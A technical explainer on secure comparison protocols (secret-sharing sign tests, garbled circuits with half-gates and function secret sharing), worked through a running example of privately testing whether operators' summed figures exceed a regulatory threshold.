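| Catrina and de Hoogh, 2010, tree | log2 ℓ | 2ℓ − log2 ℓ − 2 | 57 |
| Malten and colleagues, 2023, tree with pairs | log2 ℓ − 1 | ℓ − log2 ℓ − 1 | 26 |
| Malten and colleagues, 2023, fixed rounds, blocks of three | 3 | about ℓ/3 | 11 |

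The two tree counts cover only the comparison of c with r, so opening c adds a round. The fixed-round protocols from 2010 and 2023 use a more efficient kind of multiplication, in which the servers immediately publish a masked product. Malten and colleagues also modified the 2010 protocol slightly before counting, so that its privacy would not depend on limits to an attacker's computing power. All the protocols leave the answer, b, in shares, so the servers need one more round to open it.

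Most of the 93ℓ multiplications in Nishide and Ohta's sign test go into making r without a dealer. To make each random digit, the parties share a random number, open its square, and divide the secret number by the square root. The result is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and they convert it to 1 or 0. This takes two multiplications per digit. Checking that the digits form a number below p takes another 17ℓ, and the count allows for four attempts, for a total of 4 × 19ℓ = 76ℓ. The rest of the sign test takes 17ℓ + 1 multiplications, or 545 at ℓ = 32, which is a fairer comparison with the tree's 57. Modulo 2^ℓ, every string of ℓ digits is a valid number, so the parties can skip the check.

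Protocols with fewer multiplications can need more rounds. *SEPIA* (Burkhart, Strasser and colleagues, 2009), a system for pooling network traffic data, changes one part of Nishide and Ohta's protocol to process the digits in sequence. At ℓ = 32, this cuts the multiplications from 8,933 to 773, or to 517 when one of the numbers is public, but raises the rounds from 15 to 74. The change suited SEPIA because it ran thousands of comparisons at once in the same rounds. Burkhart and colleagues acknowledge that protocols with few rounds are faster when there are few comparisons, as there would be in compute reporting.

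### Masks with shared digits, and Rabbit

All these methods need a random r that the servers hold in shares, both as a number and as binary digits. Escudero and colleagues introduced an efficient form of this in 2020, called edaBits. For example, if r is 11 modulo 16, server A could hold 6 and server B could hold 5 as shares of the number. For its binary digits, 1011, A could hold 1100 and B could hold 0111, which give 1011 when combined with XOR.

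Because the digits have their own shares modulo 2, the servers can run the comparison on single bits instead of 32-digit numbers. Malten and colleagues' formulas for their tree with pairs imply that with five parties and ℓ = 32, each party would send about 180 bits online instead of 1,900, and about 2,200 bits offline instead of 9,100. The comparison would take one extra round. These estimates assume that most parties are honest and that the parties making the edaBits follow the protocol.

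Rabbit, a 2021 protocol by Makri and colleagues, builds on edaBits, and later work often uses it as a benchmark. According to Yu and colleagues, it combines them with a digit comparison based on the 2006 work of Damgård and his co-authors, and takes log2 ℓ + 2 rounds to compare a secret with a public number, or seven rounds for 32 digits. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance*, say that Rabbit works for any number of parties and doesn't need a modulus much larger than the inputs, but that preparing its random values can take dozens of times the resources of the online phase. Malten and colleagues think that Rabbit uses the wrong circuit for its digit comparison. By their formula, Rabbit's circuit takes 80 multiplications at ℓ = 32, against 57 for the tree.

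### Two rounds with a dealer

A dealer can produce random values that would take the parties a great deal of work to make together. Wang and colleagues use such values to find the sign of a number modulo a prime in two online rounds.

First the servers open c. For each position i, they then calculate shares of

h_i = 1 + (digit of c) − (digit of r) + (the number of higher positions where c and r differ).

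h_i is 0 only at a position where c has a 0, r has a 1 and all the higher digits are equal. Otherwise it lies between 1 and ℓ + 1. The servers can therefore use a polynomial that equals 1 when h_i is 0 and equals 0 when h_i is any whole number from 1 to ℓ + 1. To evaluate it they need shares of the powers of h_i, which would normally take many multiplications.

The dealer removes those multiplications by handing out shares of a random number g_i and its powers up to ℓ + 1 for each position i. In the second round, the servers open h_i − g_i for every position. Since h_i is this public difference plus g_i, the servers can use the binomial theorem to compute shares of the powers of h_i locally. Adding up the results for all positions gives shares of the comparison bit. The full sign test runs two such comparisons in parallel, so with 32 digits the dealer must supply 2 × 32 × 33 = 2,112 shared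 powers.

The polynomial method requires division by (ℓ + 1)!, which is impossible modulo 2^ℓ. For that modulus, Wang and colleagues use a tree again but let each gate combine more than two inputs. With eight inputs per gate, the tree for 32 digits has two levels instead of five. The dealer must supply 255 shared values for each eight-input gate, because it prepares a product for every combination of inputs.

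Wang and colleagues list the 2006 and 2007 protocols as taking 44 and 15 online rounds. Nishide and Ohta's totals include rounds for making random values, so part of the drop to two rounds comes from a change in what is counted. The drop also depends on a dealer that never sees the online messages.

### Perfect and statistical hiding

A mask hides a number perfectly if the opened value c has the same distribution whatever the number is. A uniformly random mask r from 0 to 2^ℓ − 1 does this when the masking is done modulo 2^ℓ, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power would learn nothing about the number from c.

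Some protocols, such as Catrina and de Hoogh's from 2010, use a mask much longer than the secret and a modulus large enough that the sum never wraps around. With a prime modulus, this can save a second comparison. The mask then hides the secret statistically, meaning that the opened values for two different secrets have almost the same distribution. If the mask is s binary digits longer than the secret, the distributions differ by at most about 2^−s, or about one in a trillion when s = 40.

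The extra digits, called statistical slack, have to fit into the modulus. A 32-digit difference with 40 digits of slack needs more than 72 digits, too many for a 64-digit machine word. An implementer who shortens the mask to save space can expose the sum. Suppose the difference is −10,000 units, as in the running example, and the servers add a mask between 0 and 99,999 without wrapping around. If the mask is 50,000, they open c = 40,000. Anyone who knows the mask's range can work out that the difference lies between −59,999 and 40,000, so S must be between 940,001 and 1,040,000. The servers therefore learn S to within a few per cent of T from c, which was supposed to reveal nothing about S.

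The word "statistical" can also refer to the chance of an error. Wang and colleagues classify Rabbit as perfect modulo 2^ℓ but only statistical modulo a prime, because the two forms of an edaBit may then differ when the number wraps around. Their own protocols avoid this because the dealer knows r and can write out its digits exactly. They claim perfect security only for the comparison protocol, and the system underneath may still have a small chance of failing to detect a cheating party.

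### Why each mask works only once

Suppose the sum is 990,000 units in one quarter and 1,040,000 in the next, and the servers use the same r both times. Subtracting one opened value from the other cancels the mask, so the servers learn that the sum grew by exactly 50,000 units. If b also changed from 0 to 1, they know that the first sum was between 950,000 and 999,999. The servers need fresh Beaver triples for the same reason.

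However, one mask can safely serve two tests of the same sum. If the regulator tests S against both T and a lower guard-band threshold, the two differences are a known distance apart, so the second opened value reveals nothing beyond the first. The sign test by Wang and colleagues relies on this when it compares two shifted versions of one masked number with r. Each comparison still needs its own triples or other random values.

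Multiplying by a secret number is a much weaker way to hide the difference. Malten and colleagues discuss a 2009 protocol by Kerschbaum, Biswas and de Hoogh in which the parties multiply y by a large random positive number, subtract a smaller random one and open the result. Anyone can read the sign directly, and the online phase takes one round. But the opened number also reveals information about the size of y. Before the subtraction, a multiplier of 1,013 and a difference of −10,000 give −10,130,000. An observer who knows that the multiplier was between 1,000 and 1,999 can narrow the difference to three whole numbers: −10,130, −10,000 and −8,104. Subtracting a small secret number makes the exact difference harder to identify, but that number must stay below half the smallest multiplier to keep the sign correct. The observer would still know that the sum was between about 5,000 and 10,000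 units short of T. Malten and colleagues consider the three-round protocol more efficient because hiding the size properly here would require such large numbers.

### Checking the range of each input

The same sign test can stop an operator from entering a negative or enormous figure. Burkhart and colleagues include an optional check of this kind, in which the servers compare every private input with a maximum and disqualify participants who exceed it.

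To enforce the limit of 400 million units, the servers test that x_i − 400,000,001 is negative. A negative entry would pass this test, so they must also test that x_i is not negative. The two tested numbers differ by a public constant, so one mask per operator is enough for both tests.

For five operators, the check takes ten sign tests, or about 570 multiplications with the basic tree. The tests can all run in parallel, so the check takes no more rounds than a single test, plus one round to open the tests' results. The servers should finish the check before they open b, since otherwise an operator could distort the result with an invalid entry and still learn the answer.

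## Comparing with a garbled circuit

In the methods based on binary digits, the servers exchange messages at every level of the tree. With a garbled circuit, one server, the garbler, encrypts the whole comparison, and the other, the evaluator, works through it alone without seeing any of the values. The number of rounds therefore stays the same however long the numbers are, but the servers exchange more data because they send each hidden digit as a random string of κ = 128 bits.

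The method, which Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s, needs the computation written as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates joined by wires that each carry a 0 or a 1. Nearly all the gates here are XOR or AND gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

### Garbling one AND gate

For an AND gate with input wires a and b and output wire c, the garbler draws two random 128-bit labels for each wire, one for 0 and one for 1. It then encrypts the correct output label under each pair of input labels.

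| a | b | c | Encrypted row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | H(A0, B0) ⊕ C0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | H(A0, B1) ⊕ C0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | H(A1, B0) ⊕ C0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | H(A1, B1) ⊕ C1 |

H is a hash function that turns two labels into a 128-bit string that looks random to anyone missing either label. The evaluator gets only the four encrypted rows and one label for each input wire.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0, so the evaluator holds A1 and B0. It computes H(A1, B0), XORs the result with the third row and gets C0. It cannot open the other rows because it lacks A0 and B1. It also doesn't know that C0 stands for 0, since both output labels are random strings. It uses C0 as an input label for the next gate.

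The garbler has to shuffle the rows, because an evaluator that opened the third row of an unshuffled table would know that a = 1 and b = 0. In the textbook version, the evaluator tries the rows until one decrypts properly. This takes 2.5 attempts on average, and each row is twice as long as a label, according to Rosulek and Roy, in *Three Halves Make a Whole?*

The garbler adds a visible "select bit" to the end of each label. The two labels on a wire have opposite select bits, and the garbler chooses at random which label gets the 0. The garbler then sorts the rows by select bits, so the evaluator can go straight to the right row without guessing. The select bits reveal nothing about a or b.

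### Giving the evaluator its own labels

The garbler can send the labels for its own input directly, since they look random to the evaluator. Delivering the labels for the evaluator's input is harder. The evaluator would give away its share if it told the garbler its digits, and it could run the circuit on any input it liked if the garbler sent both labels for every digit.

Oblivious transfer solves this problem. The garbler offers two labels and the evaluator receives the one it chooses. The garbler doesn't learn which label the evaluator chose, and the evaluator learns nothing about the other label.

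With a dealer, the transfer needs only XOR. In the offline phase, the dealer gives the garbler two random strings, K0 and K1, and gives the evaluator a random bit z and the matching string K_z. Online, they take two steps:

1. To get the label for its digit v, the evaluator sends d = v ⊕ z. The garbler cannot work out v because it doesn't know z.
2. If d = 0, the garbler masks the label for 0 with K0 and the label for 1 with K1. If d = 1, it swaps K0 and K1. It sends both masked labels.

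In either case, K_z masks the label for v, so the evaluator can recover only that label. For example, if v = 1 and z = 0, then d = 1, and the garbler masks the label for 1 with K0, which the evaluator has.

Without a dealer, the two servers can start with a few transfers based on public-key cryptography and extend them to many more with little extra computation. Boyle, Chandran and colleagues estimate in *Function Secret Sharing for Mixed-Mode and Fixed-Point Secure Computation* that the initial transfers take about 20 milliseconds and that the servers can then perform over 500,000 transfers per second. A share in the running example has 32 digits, so it needs only 32 transfers.

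### Free XOR and half-gates

Four rows of 128 bits make 512 bits per gate. Kolesnikov and Schneider found in 2008 that XOR gates need no rows if the garbler draws one secret string R for the whole circuit and, on every wire, makes the label for 1 equal to the label for 0 XORed with R.

For example, with four-digit labels, let R = 1011.

| Wire | Label for 0 | Label for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0110 | 1101 |
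| b | 1100 | 0111 |
| a ⊕ b | 1010 | 0001 |

The evaluator gets the output label by XORing the two input labels. If a and b are both 1, then 1101 ⊕ 0111 = 1010, which is the label for 0. R cancels when it occurs twice and remains when it occurs once, so the result is the label for a ⊕ b.

Free XOR requires a stronger hash function, one whose outputs look random even when the inputs differ by the secret R and R is also XORed into the results. Rosulek and Roy call this property circular correlation robustness.

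AND gates still need rows, but the garbler can leave one out by choosing an output label that makes the first row all zeros. The evaluator can then fill in that row itself. This trick, called row reduction, leaves three rows per gate.

Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, reduced this to two by splitting the AND gate into "half-gates". In each half, one server knows one of the inputs. For a random bit r,

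a AND b = (a AND r) ⊕ (a AND (b ⊕ r)).

The garbler picks r, so the first half needs only two rows, one for each value of a. If r is 0, both rows contain the label for 0. If r is 1, each row contains the label for its value of a.

In the second half, the evaluator knows b ⊕ r, which reveals nothing about b because r is random. This half also needs two rows, one for each value of b ⊕ r. If b ⊕ r is 0, the output is 0 whatever a is, so its row contains the label for 0. If b ⊕ r is 1, the output equals a, so its row contains a correction that turns the evaluator's label for a into the right output label.

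Row reduction removes one row from each half, leaving two in total. Joining the halves takes only a free XOR. The garbler uses the select bit of b's label for 0 as r, so the select bit that the evaluator sees on wire b is b ⊕ r, and the garbler doesn't have to send it separately.

An AND gate therefore takes 2 × 128 = 256 bits. The evaluator has to compute two hashes instead of one, but running time still fell by up to 25% in Zahur and colleagues' benchmarks because the servers had less data to send. *Securely Instantiating ‘Half Gates’ Garbling in the Standard Model* (Acharya, Azari and colleagues) describes the scheme as widely adopted.

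### The circuit for S − T

The two servers already hold shares of S − T, so the circuit only has to add the shares and output the leading digit of the result.

In each column, let p and q be the digits of the two shares and u the carry coming in from the right. The carry going out is

u ⊕ ((p ⊕ u) AND (q ⊕ u)).

This is 1 when at least two of the three digits are 1, which is the usual rule for carrying. It takes only one AND gate. The leading digit of the sum is p ⊕ q ⊕ u in the top column, which takes no AND gates.

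The small example modulo 16, with shares of 9 and 5, shows the circuit at work.

| | Digit worth 8 | Digit worth 4 | Digit worth 2 | Digit worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A's share, 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Server B's share, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry in | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output of the AND gate | no gate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry out | not needed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The leading digit is 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 = 1, so the difference is negative and b = 0.

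With 32-digit shares, the circuit has 31 such columns and 31 AND gates. Half-gates use 256 bits per AND gate, so the circuit takes 31 × 256 = 7,936 bits, or about 1 KB.

In the running example, S − T is −10,000, which the servers store as 4,294,957,296. If server A's share is 3,000,000,000, server B's is 1,294,957,296. A's leading digit is 1 and B's is 0. Their lower digits are worth 852,516,352 and 1,294,957,296, which add up to 2,147,473,648. This is 10,000 short of the 2,147,483,648 needed for a carry, so the leading digit of the sum stays 1 and b = 0.

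The carries pass through 31 AND gates one after another. With secret shares, that would take 31 rounds, which is why the servers used a tree. In a garbled circuit, the evaluator works through the chain by itself, so its length doesn't add rounds. Malten and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a comparison circuit with few multiplications, which correspond to AND gates here, and criticise an existing garbled-circuit protocol for using a circuit designed to save rounds.

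The garbler sends the regulator a hash of each of the two output labels, along with the bit each label stands for. The evaluator sends the regulator the one output label it obtained. The regulator hashes that label and finds the matching hash, which gives b. Neither server learns b unless the regulator announces it. The evaluator cannot fake the answer because it cannot compute the other label.

The whole exchange takes three rounds: the evaluator's choices for the oblivious transfers, the garbler's reply with the circuit and the labels, and the message to the regulator. The tree with pairs takes six, including opening c and b.

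### Counting the input labels

The input labels take more data than the circuit. Server A sends 32 labels for its own share, or 4,096 bits. For server B's share, A sends two masked labels per digit, or 8,192 bits, and B sends 32 bits to make its choices. With the circuit, the total is 20,256 bits, or about 2.5 KB.

Boyle and colleagues describe a version with less online traffic. A dealer picks a random mask, gives it to the evaluator and garbles a circuit that removes the mask before finding the leading digit. The evaluator adds the mask to its share and sends the result to the garbler. The garbler adds its own share to get S − T plus the mask, and returns one label for each digit of that number.

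The garbler learns nothing because it doesn't know the mask, and the evaluator sees only labels. The dealer can send the garbled circuit beforehand, which leaves 32 + 4,096 = 4,128 bits to send online. That is far more than with function secret sharing, where each server sends only 32 bits.

### Smaller than half-gates

Zahur and colleagues proved that two rows per AND gate is the minimum for a broad class of schemes that included every practical one known at the time. In those schemes, the evaluator combines labels, rows and hashes by XOR in a fixed pattern.

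Rosulek and Roy got below that limit by cutting each label in half and letting the evaluator compute the two halves in different ways. The evaluator uses a few encrypted control bits, which the garbler chooses partly at random, to determine which combination to use. An AND gate then takes 1.5κ + 5 bits, or 197 when κ = 128. This is 23% less than with half-gates, but it requires up to 50% more calls to the hash function.

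In 2025, three groups published schemes that send about one bit per gate. In *BitGC* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the garbler sends an encrypted random seed and one bit for each gate. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, lets the evaluator expand the seed and reconstruct the garbled tables without decrypting the seed.

BitGC's security depends on certain lattice problems being hard, and on the encryption staying secure even when it encrypts data that depends on its own key (circular security). In *A Unified Framework for Succinct Garbling from Homomorphic Secret Sharing*, Ishai, Li and Lin (2025) reach one bit per gate from similar circular-security assumptions, some of them about other mathematical groups. For circuits with a few million gates, they estimate that their garbled circuits can be a hundred times smaller than Yao's, but much slower to make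 and evaluate.

The fastest scheme in *BitGC Made (More) Efficient* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has free XOR and takes 5 bits per AND gate. Garbling the standard AES-128 cipher with it took two minutes on one processor core and produced a 4 KB circuit. That circuit has about 6,400 AND gates, so half-gates would take about 205 KB.

The running example's circuit has 31 AND gates and 92 XOR gates, which gives the following sizes without input labels:

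| Scheme | Bits per AND gate | Bits per XOR gate | Whole circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1,024 | 1,024 | 125,952 bits |
| Select bits | 512 | 512 | 62,976 bits |
| Row reduction to three rows | 384 | 384 | 47,232 bits |
| Free XOR with three rows | 384 | 0 | 11,904 bits |
| Half-gates | 256 | 0 | 7,936 bits |
| Three-halves | 197 | 0 | 6,107 bits |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 155 bits, plus the encrypted seed |

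For one comparison per quarter, the size reductions from schemes newer than half-gates are hardly worth having. Three-halves garbling would save 229 bytes. The scheme by Zhang and colleagues would save less than 1 KB before counting the seed. At its average speed on AES, garbling 31 gates would take about 0.6 seconds, and it could take longer because such a small circuit gains less from processing many gates together. With half-gates, the garbler and evaluator together compute 186 hashes, which takes less than a millionth of a second at the speed that Boyle and colleagues assume for one processor core.

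### All five operators garbling together

With two servers, the circuit has 31 AND gates whether there are five operators or fifty. If the operators can't find two servers they trust not to collude, they could run the garbled circuit among themselves, but then they have to decide who garbles it.

The five operators cannot simply appoint one of themselves to garble the circuit. Heath (2025) points out in the lecture notes *Multiparty Garbled Circuits* that a garbler who colludes with even one evaluator learns everyone's inputs. The evaluator has the labels for all the input wires, and the garbler knows which values they stand for.

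*The Round Complexity of Secure Protocols* (Beaver, Micali and Rogaway, 1990) solved this by having all the parties, here the operators, garble the circuit together. Each operator draws its own two labels for each wire. The operators also hold shares of a random bit for each wire, which determines whether that wire's labels are swapped. No operator knows the bit, so none can tell which of its own labels stands for 0 and which for 1.

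The operators encrypt each row by combining random-looking strings derived from all five operators' labels. To open the row, an evaluator needs all five labels on each input wire, and then gets all five labels for the output wire. In the version Heath describes, an honest operator's figure stays private even if the other four collude, as long as they follow the protocol.

The operators use a secret-sharing protocol to build the rows, but each operator computes the random-looking strings from its own labels on its own machine. If they ran AES inside the protocol instead, each use of the cipher would take about 6,400 × 5², or 160,000, oblivious transfers. They can build all the gates at the same time, so the number of rounds doesn't depend on the size of the circuit.

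Their circuit is larger because it has to add five private figures instead of two shares. Operator 1 can subtract T from its own figure first. Adding five numbers takes four additions of 31 AND gates each, or 124 in total. Each garbled gate is also larger, with four rows of five labels each, or 2,560 bits. The AND gates alone take 317,440 bits, about 40 KB.

The number of input labels also grows with the number of operators. To enter a digit, its owner learns the wire's random bit and announces the digit XORed with it. Every operator then sends its label for the announced value to all the others. Malten and colleagues estimate that each operator sends ℓκ(n − 1) bits to enter one number of ℓ digits. With five operators, 32-digit numbers and 128-bit labels, that is 32 × 128 × 4 = 16,384 bits, or about 2 KB. Entering all five operators' numbers takes five times as much.

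| Operators | AND gates | Garbled AND gates | Labels each operator sends for one figure | Labels each operator sends for all figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 4 KB | 0.5 KB | 1 KB |
| 5 | 124 | 40 KB | 2 KB | 10 KB |
| 10 | 279 | 179 KB | 4.6 KB | 46 KB |

The operators can avoid much of this by adding their figures as secret shares first. Malten and colleagues describe a four-round protocol that uses a garbled circuit only to compare the opened number c with the digits of the mask r. The operators then enter only one number online, however many operators there are, so the paper's estimate of ℓκ(n − 1) covers all the input labels. This comes to 2 KB per operator, which is much more than the roughly 180 bits per party for the paper's own tree with edaBits, but trivial for a quarterly report.

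One advantage of entering the figures directly is that the range tests become unnecessary. If the circuit gives each operator only 28 input bits, no operator can enter a negative number or anything above 268,435,455 units, and five such figures always fit in the 32-bit ring. The operators would have to subtract T inside the circuit, which takes up to 31 more AND gates, but with two servers the ten range tests from the previous section would add 310, or about 10 KB with half-gates.

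The 1990 protocol also protects against malicious parties if most parties are honest. Each party must prove to the others that it made its part of the circuit correctly. Later protocols don't need an honest majority. *Low Cost Constant Round MPC Combining BMR and Oblivious Transfer* presents two that remain secure when all but one party are malicious.

### A garbler that builds the wrong circuit

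With two semi-honest servers, the evaluator has to trust that the garbler encrypted the agreed circuit. It cannot check this from the encrypted rows, which look random whatever they contain. With half-gates, the evaluator even performs the same steps for an AND gate as for a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1.

If server A garbles the last AND gate as a NAND gate, the final carry flips, and b flips with it. A total of 990,000 units would then raise an alarm, and one of 1,040,000 would pass. A malicious garbler could also build a circuit that always gives b = 0, or one that outputs some other digit of S − T, which the garbler would learn if the regulator announced the result. Authenticated garbling prevents such substitutions by having both servers build the circuit together, with codes that let the evaluator detect a gate that differs from the agreed one.

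A correct circuit still doesn't guarantee correct inputs. Server A could subtract 50,000 from its share before entering it, and the circuit, even if evaluated honestly, would then compute a total of 990,000 instead of 1,040,000. The operators therefore need to authenticate the shares they send, so that a server cannot change its share of the total unnoticed.

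## Comparing with function secret sharing

Once the inputs are known, function secret sharing needs only one round, in which two servers each send the other one 32-digit number. This avoids the many rounds of secret sharing and the heavy traffic of garbled circuits. However, somebody has to prepare a pair of matching keys beforehand, and anyone who knows how the keys were made can work out S from that round's messages.

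### Splitting a function instead of a number

In ordinary secret sharing, the number is secret and the function is public. Function secret sharing reverses this. A dealer splits a secret function f into two keys and gives one to each of two servers. Each server can evaluate its key on any public input x without communicating with the other, and the two results add up to f(x). Neither key alone reveals anything about f except the size of its inputs and outputs.

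A distributed comparison function applies function secret sharing to a function f that outputs a fixed value β when its input x is below a hidden point α, and 0 otherwise. The dealer could share f by listing f(x) for every x and splitting each entry into two shares. With 32-bit inputs and outputs, each server would store a table of about 17 GB. The construction by Boyle and colleagues needs a key of only 668 bytes per server.

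### One hidden path through a tree

The construction uses a binary tree with one leaf for each possible input. Each bit of the input leads to the left child if it is 0 and to the right child if it is 1. The path from the root to α is called the hidden path, and only the dealer knows it.

Each server starts at the top of the tree with its own random seed and follows the digits of x down. At every node it feeds its current seed into a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that also looks random. The output gives each child a new seed, a control bit and a value. Server A adds up the values along its route, and server B does the same and then negates its total.

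The dealer arranges the keys so that two rules hold:

- On the hidden path, the servers have unrelated seeds and opposite control bits.
- Off the hidden path, they have the same seed and the same control bit. They therefore generate the same values from there on, and B's subtractions cancel A's additions.

The route to x follows the hidden path until the first digit where x and α differ. It leaves to the left if x is below α and to the right if x is above α. So the dealer only has to make the running total β when a route leaves to the left and 0 when it leaves to the right. Later values can't change that total.

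Both keys contain the same correction word for each level, but a server applies it only if its control bit is 1. On the hidden path, exactly one server applies it, which changes the difference between the servers' values. Elsewhere, both servers apply it or neither does, so their values stay equal.

### A tree with two levels

Suppose α is 2 (10 in binary) and β is 1. Inputs 0 and 1 should give 1, and inputs 2 and 3 should give 0. The seeds have four digits, and the values are integers modulo 16. Server A starts with control bit 0 and server B with control bit 1, so only B applies the correction at the first level.

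| First level | Left child | Right child |
|---|---|---|
| Server A | seed 0110, bit 1, value 5 | seed 1010, bit 0, value 9 |
| Server B, uncorrected | seed 1101, bit 0, value 12 | seed 0011, bit 0, value 3 |
| Correction word | seed 1011, bit 1, value 8 | seed 1011, bit 1, value 8 |
| Server B, corrected | seed 0110, bit 1, value 4 | seed 1000, bit 1, value 11 |

The hidden path goes right, so the left child is not on it. The dealer set the seed correction to 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011 so that both servers get the same left seed. It set the value correction to 8 so that the left total is 5 − 4 = 1, as required for inputs below α. On the right, the seeds still differ and the total is 9 − 11 = −2, which is 14 modulo 16.

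Below the left child, the servers are identical, so the total stays at 1. Below the right child, the hidden path goes left, to input 2. Server A's control bit there is 0 and B's is 1, so B corrects again.

| Second level, right half | Left child (input 2) | Right child (input 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Server A | seed 0101, bit 1, value 7 | seed 1110, bit 0, value 2 |
| Server B, uncorrected | seed 1001, bit 1, value 4 | seed 0100, bit 1, value 10 |
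| Correction word | seed 1010, bit 1, value 6 | seed 1010, bit 1, value 6 |
| Server B, corrected | seed 0011, bit 0, value 10 | seed 1110, bit 0, value 0 |

For input 3, the total is 14 + 2 − 0 = 16, which is 0 modulo 16. For input 2, the total is 14 + 7 − 10 = 11, but it should be 0 because 2 is not below 2. The dealer fixes this with one final correction. Each server turns its last seed into a number, adds the final correction if its control bit is 1, and then adds or subtracts the result as before. At input 2, A's seed becomes 5 and B's becomes 3, so a final correction of 3 gives 11 + 5 + 3 − 3 = 16, which is again 0. At input 3, the servers have equal last seeds and control bits, so the new terms cancel and the total stays 0.

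If the remaining values in the left half come to 2 for input 0 and 14 for input 1, the servers' results are:

| Input | Server A's result | Server B's result | Sum modulo 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 14 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Server A can't find the hidden path from its key. It has the seed correction 1011 and its own seeds, 0110 on the left and 1010 on the right. The correction would fit equally well if B's uncorrected left seed were 1101 or if B's uncorrected right seed were 0001. To rule out either case, A would need B's starting seed, which it can't feasibly guess when seeds have κ = 128 digits.

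### Applying a key to the masked difference

The servers hold shares of y = S − T, but a key needs a public input. As in the methods based on binary digits, they therefore open y under a random mask r:

1. In the offline phase, the dealer draws r, makes two keys that depend on it, and sends each server one key and one share of r.
2. Online, the servers open c = y + r modulo 2^ℓ.
3. Each server evaluates its key on c and gets a share of b.
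4. Each server sends its share to the regulator, which adds the two.

The keys don't depend on the threshold T or on any operator's figure, so the dealer can deliver them months ahead, and changing T doesn't require new ones. But each reporting period needs a new mask, and therefore a new pair of keys.

Because the ring wraps around, putting the hidden point at r and testing whether c is below it can give the wrong answer. Modulo 16, b should be 1 when y is between 0 and 7. If r is 11, the corresponding values of c are 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 0, 1 and 2. A difference of 6 gives c = 1, which is below r although S is above T.

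The servers therefore have to test whether c lies in an interval that starts at r and covers half the ring, possibly wrapping around from the largest value to 0. An earlier construction needed a separate comparison key for each end of the interval.

### One key for both ends

Boyle and colleagues reduced this to one key by shifting the comparison. Adding the same constant to c and to a hidden number does not change which is larger, unless one of them wraps around the ring. The servers can detect when c wraps around, and the dealer knows when the hidden number does, so both can correct for it. With suitable constants, the two ends of the interval shift to the same hidden point, r − 1, which lets the servers evaluate one key on two different inputs.

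For the threshold test, their formula simplifies to

b = (1 if c + 2^(ℓ−1) − 1 is below r − 1) − (1 if c − 1 is below r − 1) + (1 if c is between 1 and 2^(ℓ−1)),

where the additions and subtractions inside the brackets wrap around modulo 2^ℓ. The key gives the servers shares of the first two terms. The third is public, so one server simply adds it to its share.

With ℓ = 4 and r = 11, the hidden point is 10:

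| S − T | c | Is c + 7 below 10? | Is c − 1 below 10? | Is c between 1 and 8? | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, c + 7 is 16, which wraps around to 0.

The same key can test other public intervals, but the dealer then has to supply shares of a correction for the mask's wrap-around. The servers can use these tests to check the operators' inputs. To enforce a limit of 400 million units, they test whether each x_i lies between 0 and 400 million. This takes one interval test per operator instead of two sign tests, and all five interval tests can run in the same round.

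### What the keys contain

For numbers of ℓ digits and outputs of g digits, the two keys together take

2(ℓ(κ + g + 2) + κ + g) bits.

Each of the ℓ correction words contains a seed correction of κ bits, a value correction of g bits and two control-bit corrections. Each key also has a starting seed and the final correction. When ℓ and g are both 32, a correction word takes 162 bits and a key takes 5,344 bits, so the two keys take 10,688 bits.

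The interval test adds 32 bits per server for the dealer's correction, for a total of 10,752 bits, or about 1.3 KB. In the threshold test, the parts of that correction always cancel, so the dealer could leave it out. The earlier construction, with two larger pairs of keys, would take 70,720 bits.

If the regulator wants only b, the keys can be even smaller. In the method based on binary digits, the servers only had to find the borrow, by comparing the lower digits of c with those of r. Since r's lower digits act as a hidden point, a key for 31-digit inputs and one-bit outputs can compute the borrow in a single evaluation. The dealer also gives the servers r's leading digit as a shared bit. By the formula above, the two keys take 8,380 bits.

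### Against a garbled circuit

At ℓ = 32, the servers exchange 64 bits in one online round with the method of Boyle and colleagues, compared with 4,128 bits in two rounds with a garbled circuit that a dealer prepared in advance. Neither count includes the message to the regulator. No method that turns shares of an input into shares of the answer in one round can send fewer bits than the method of Boyle and colleagues.

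Boyle and colleagues also find that the keys are smaller than the material prepared for a circuit, but this result depends on what the circuit has to do. For an interval test, they count 4ℓ − 3 AND gates, or 125 at ℓ = 32. With half-gates, these take 32,000 bits, about three times as much as the keys. The circuit removes the mask from the input, tests both ends of an arbitrary interval and puts a new mask on a 32-digit answer.

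The threshold test only has to remove the mask and read the leading digit. That takes 31 AND gates, or 7,936 bits, which is less than the 10,752 bits for the interval keys and slightly less than the smaller keys with one-bit outputs. However, the garbler also has to store 33 strings of 128 bits, from which it can derive both labels for every input wire, bringing the total to 12,160 bits. The two methods therefore need similar amounts of prepared data for this test.

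The local computation is similar too. By their count, each server makes 256 calls to the AES cipher for an interval test, while the evaluator of the 125-gate circuit makes 250.

They expect function secret sharing to do best when reducing online communication matters more than reducing offline communication, or when delay matters most. A regulator running one test a quarter has neither problem, and would save a few kilobytes and a fraction of a second by using function secret sharing.

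### A dealer can unmask the sum

The dealer knows r, so if it also sees c, it can subtract r from c to get y. Since T is public, it then knows S. In the running example, suppose r is 3,000,000,000 and the servers open c = 2,999,990,000. Anyone who knows both numbers can work out that S is 990,000, which is 10,000 units below the threshold.

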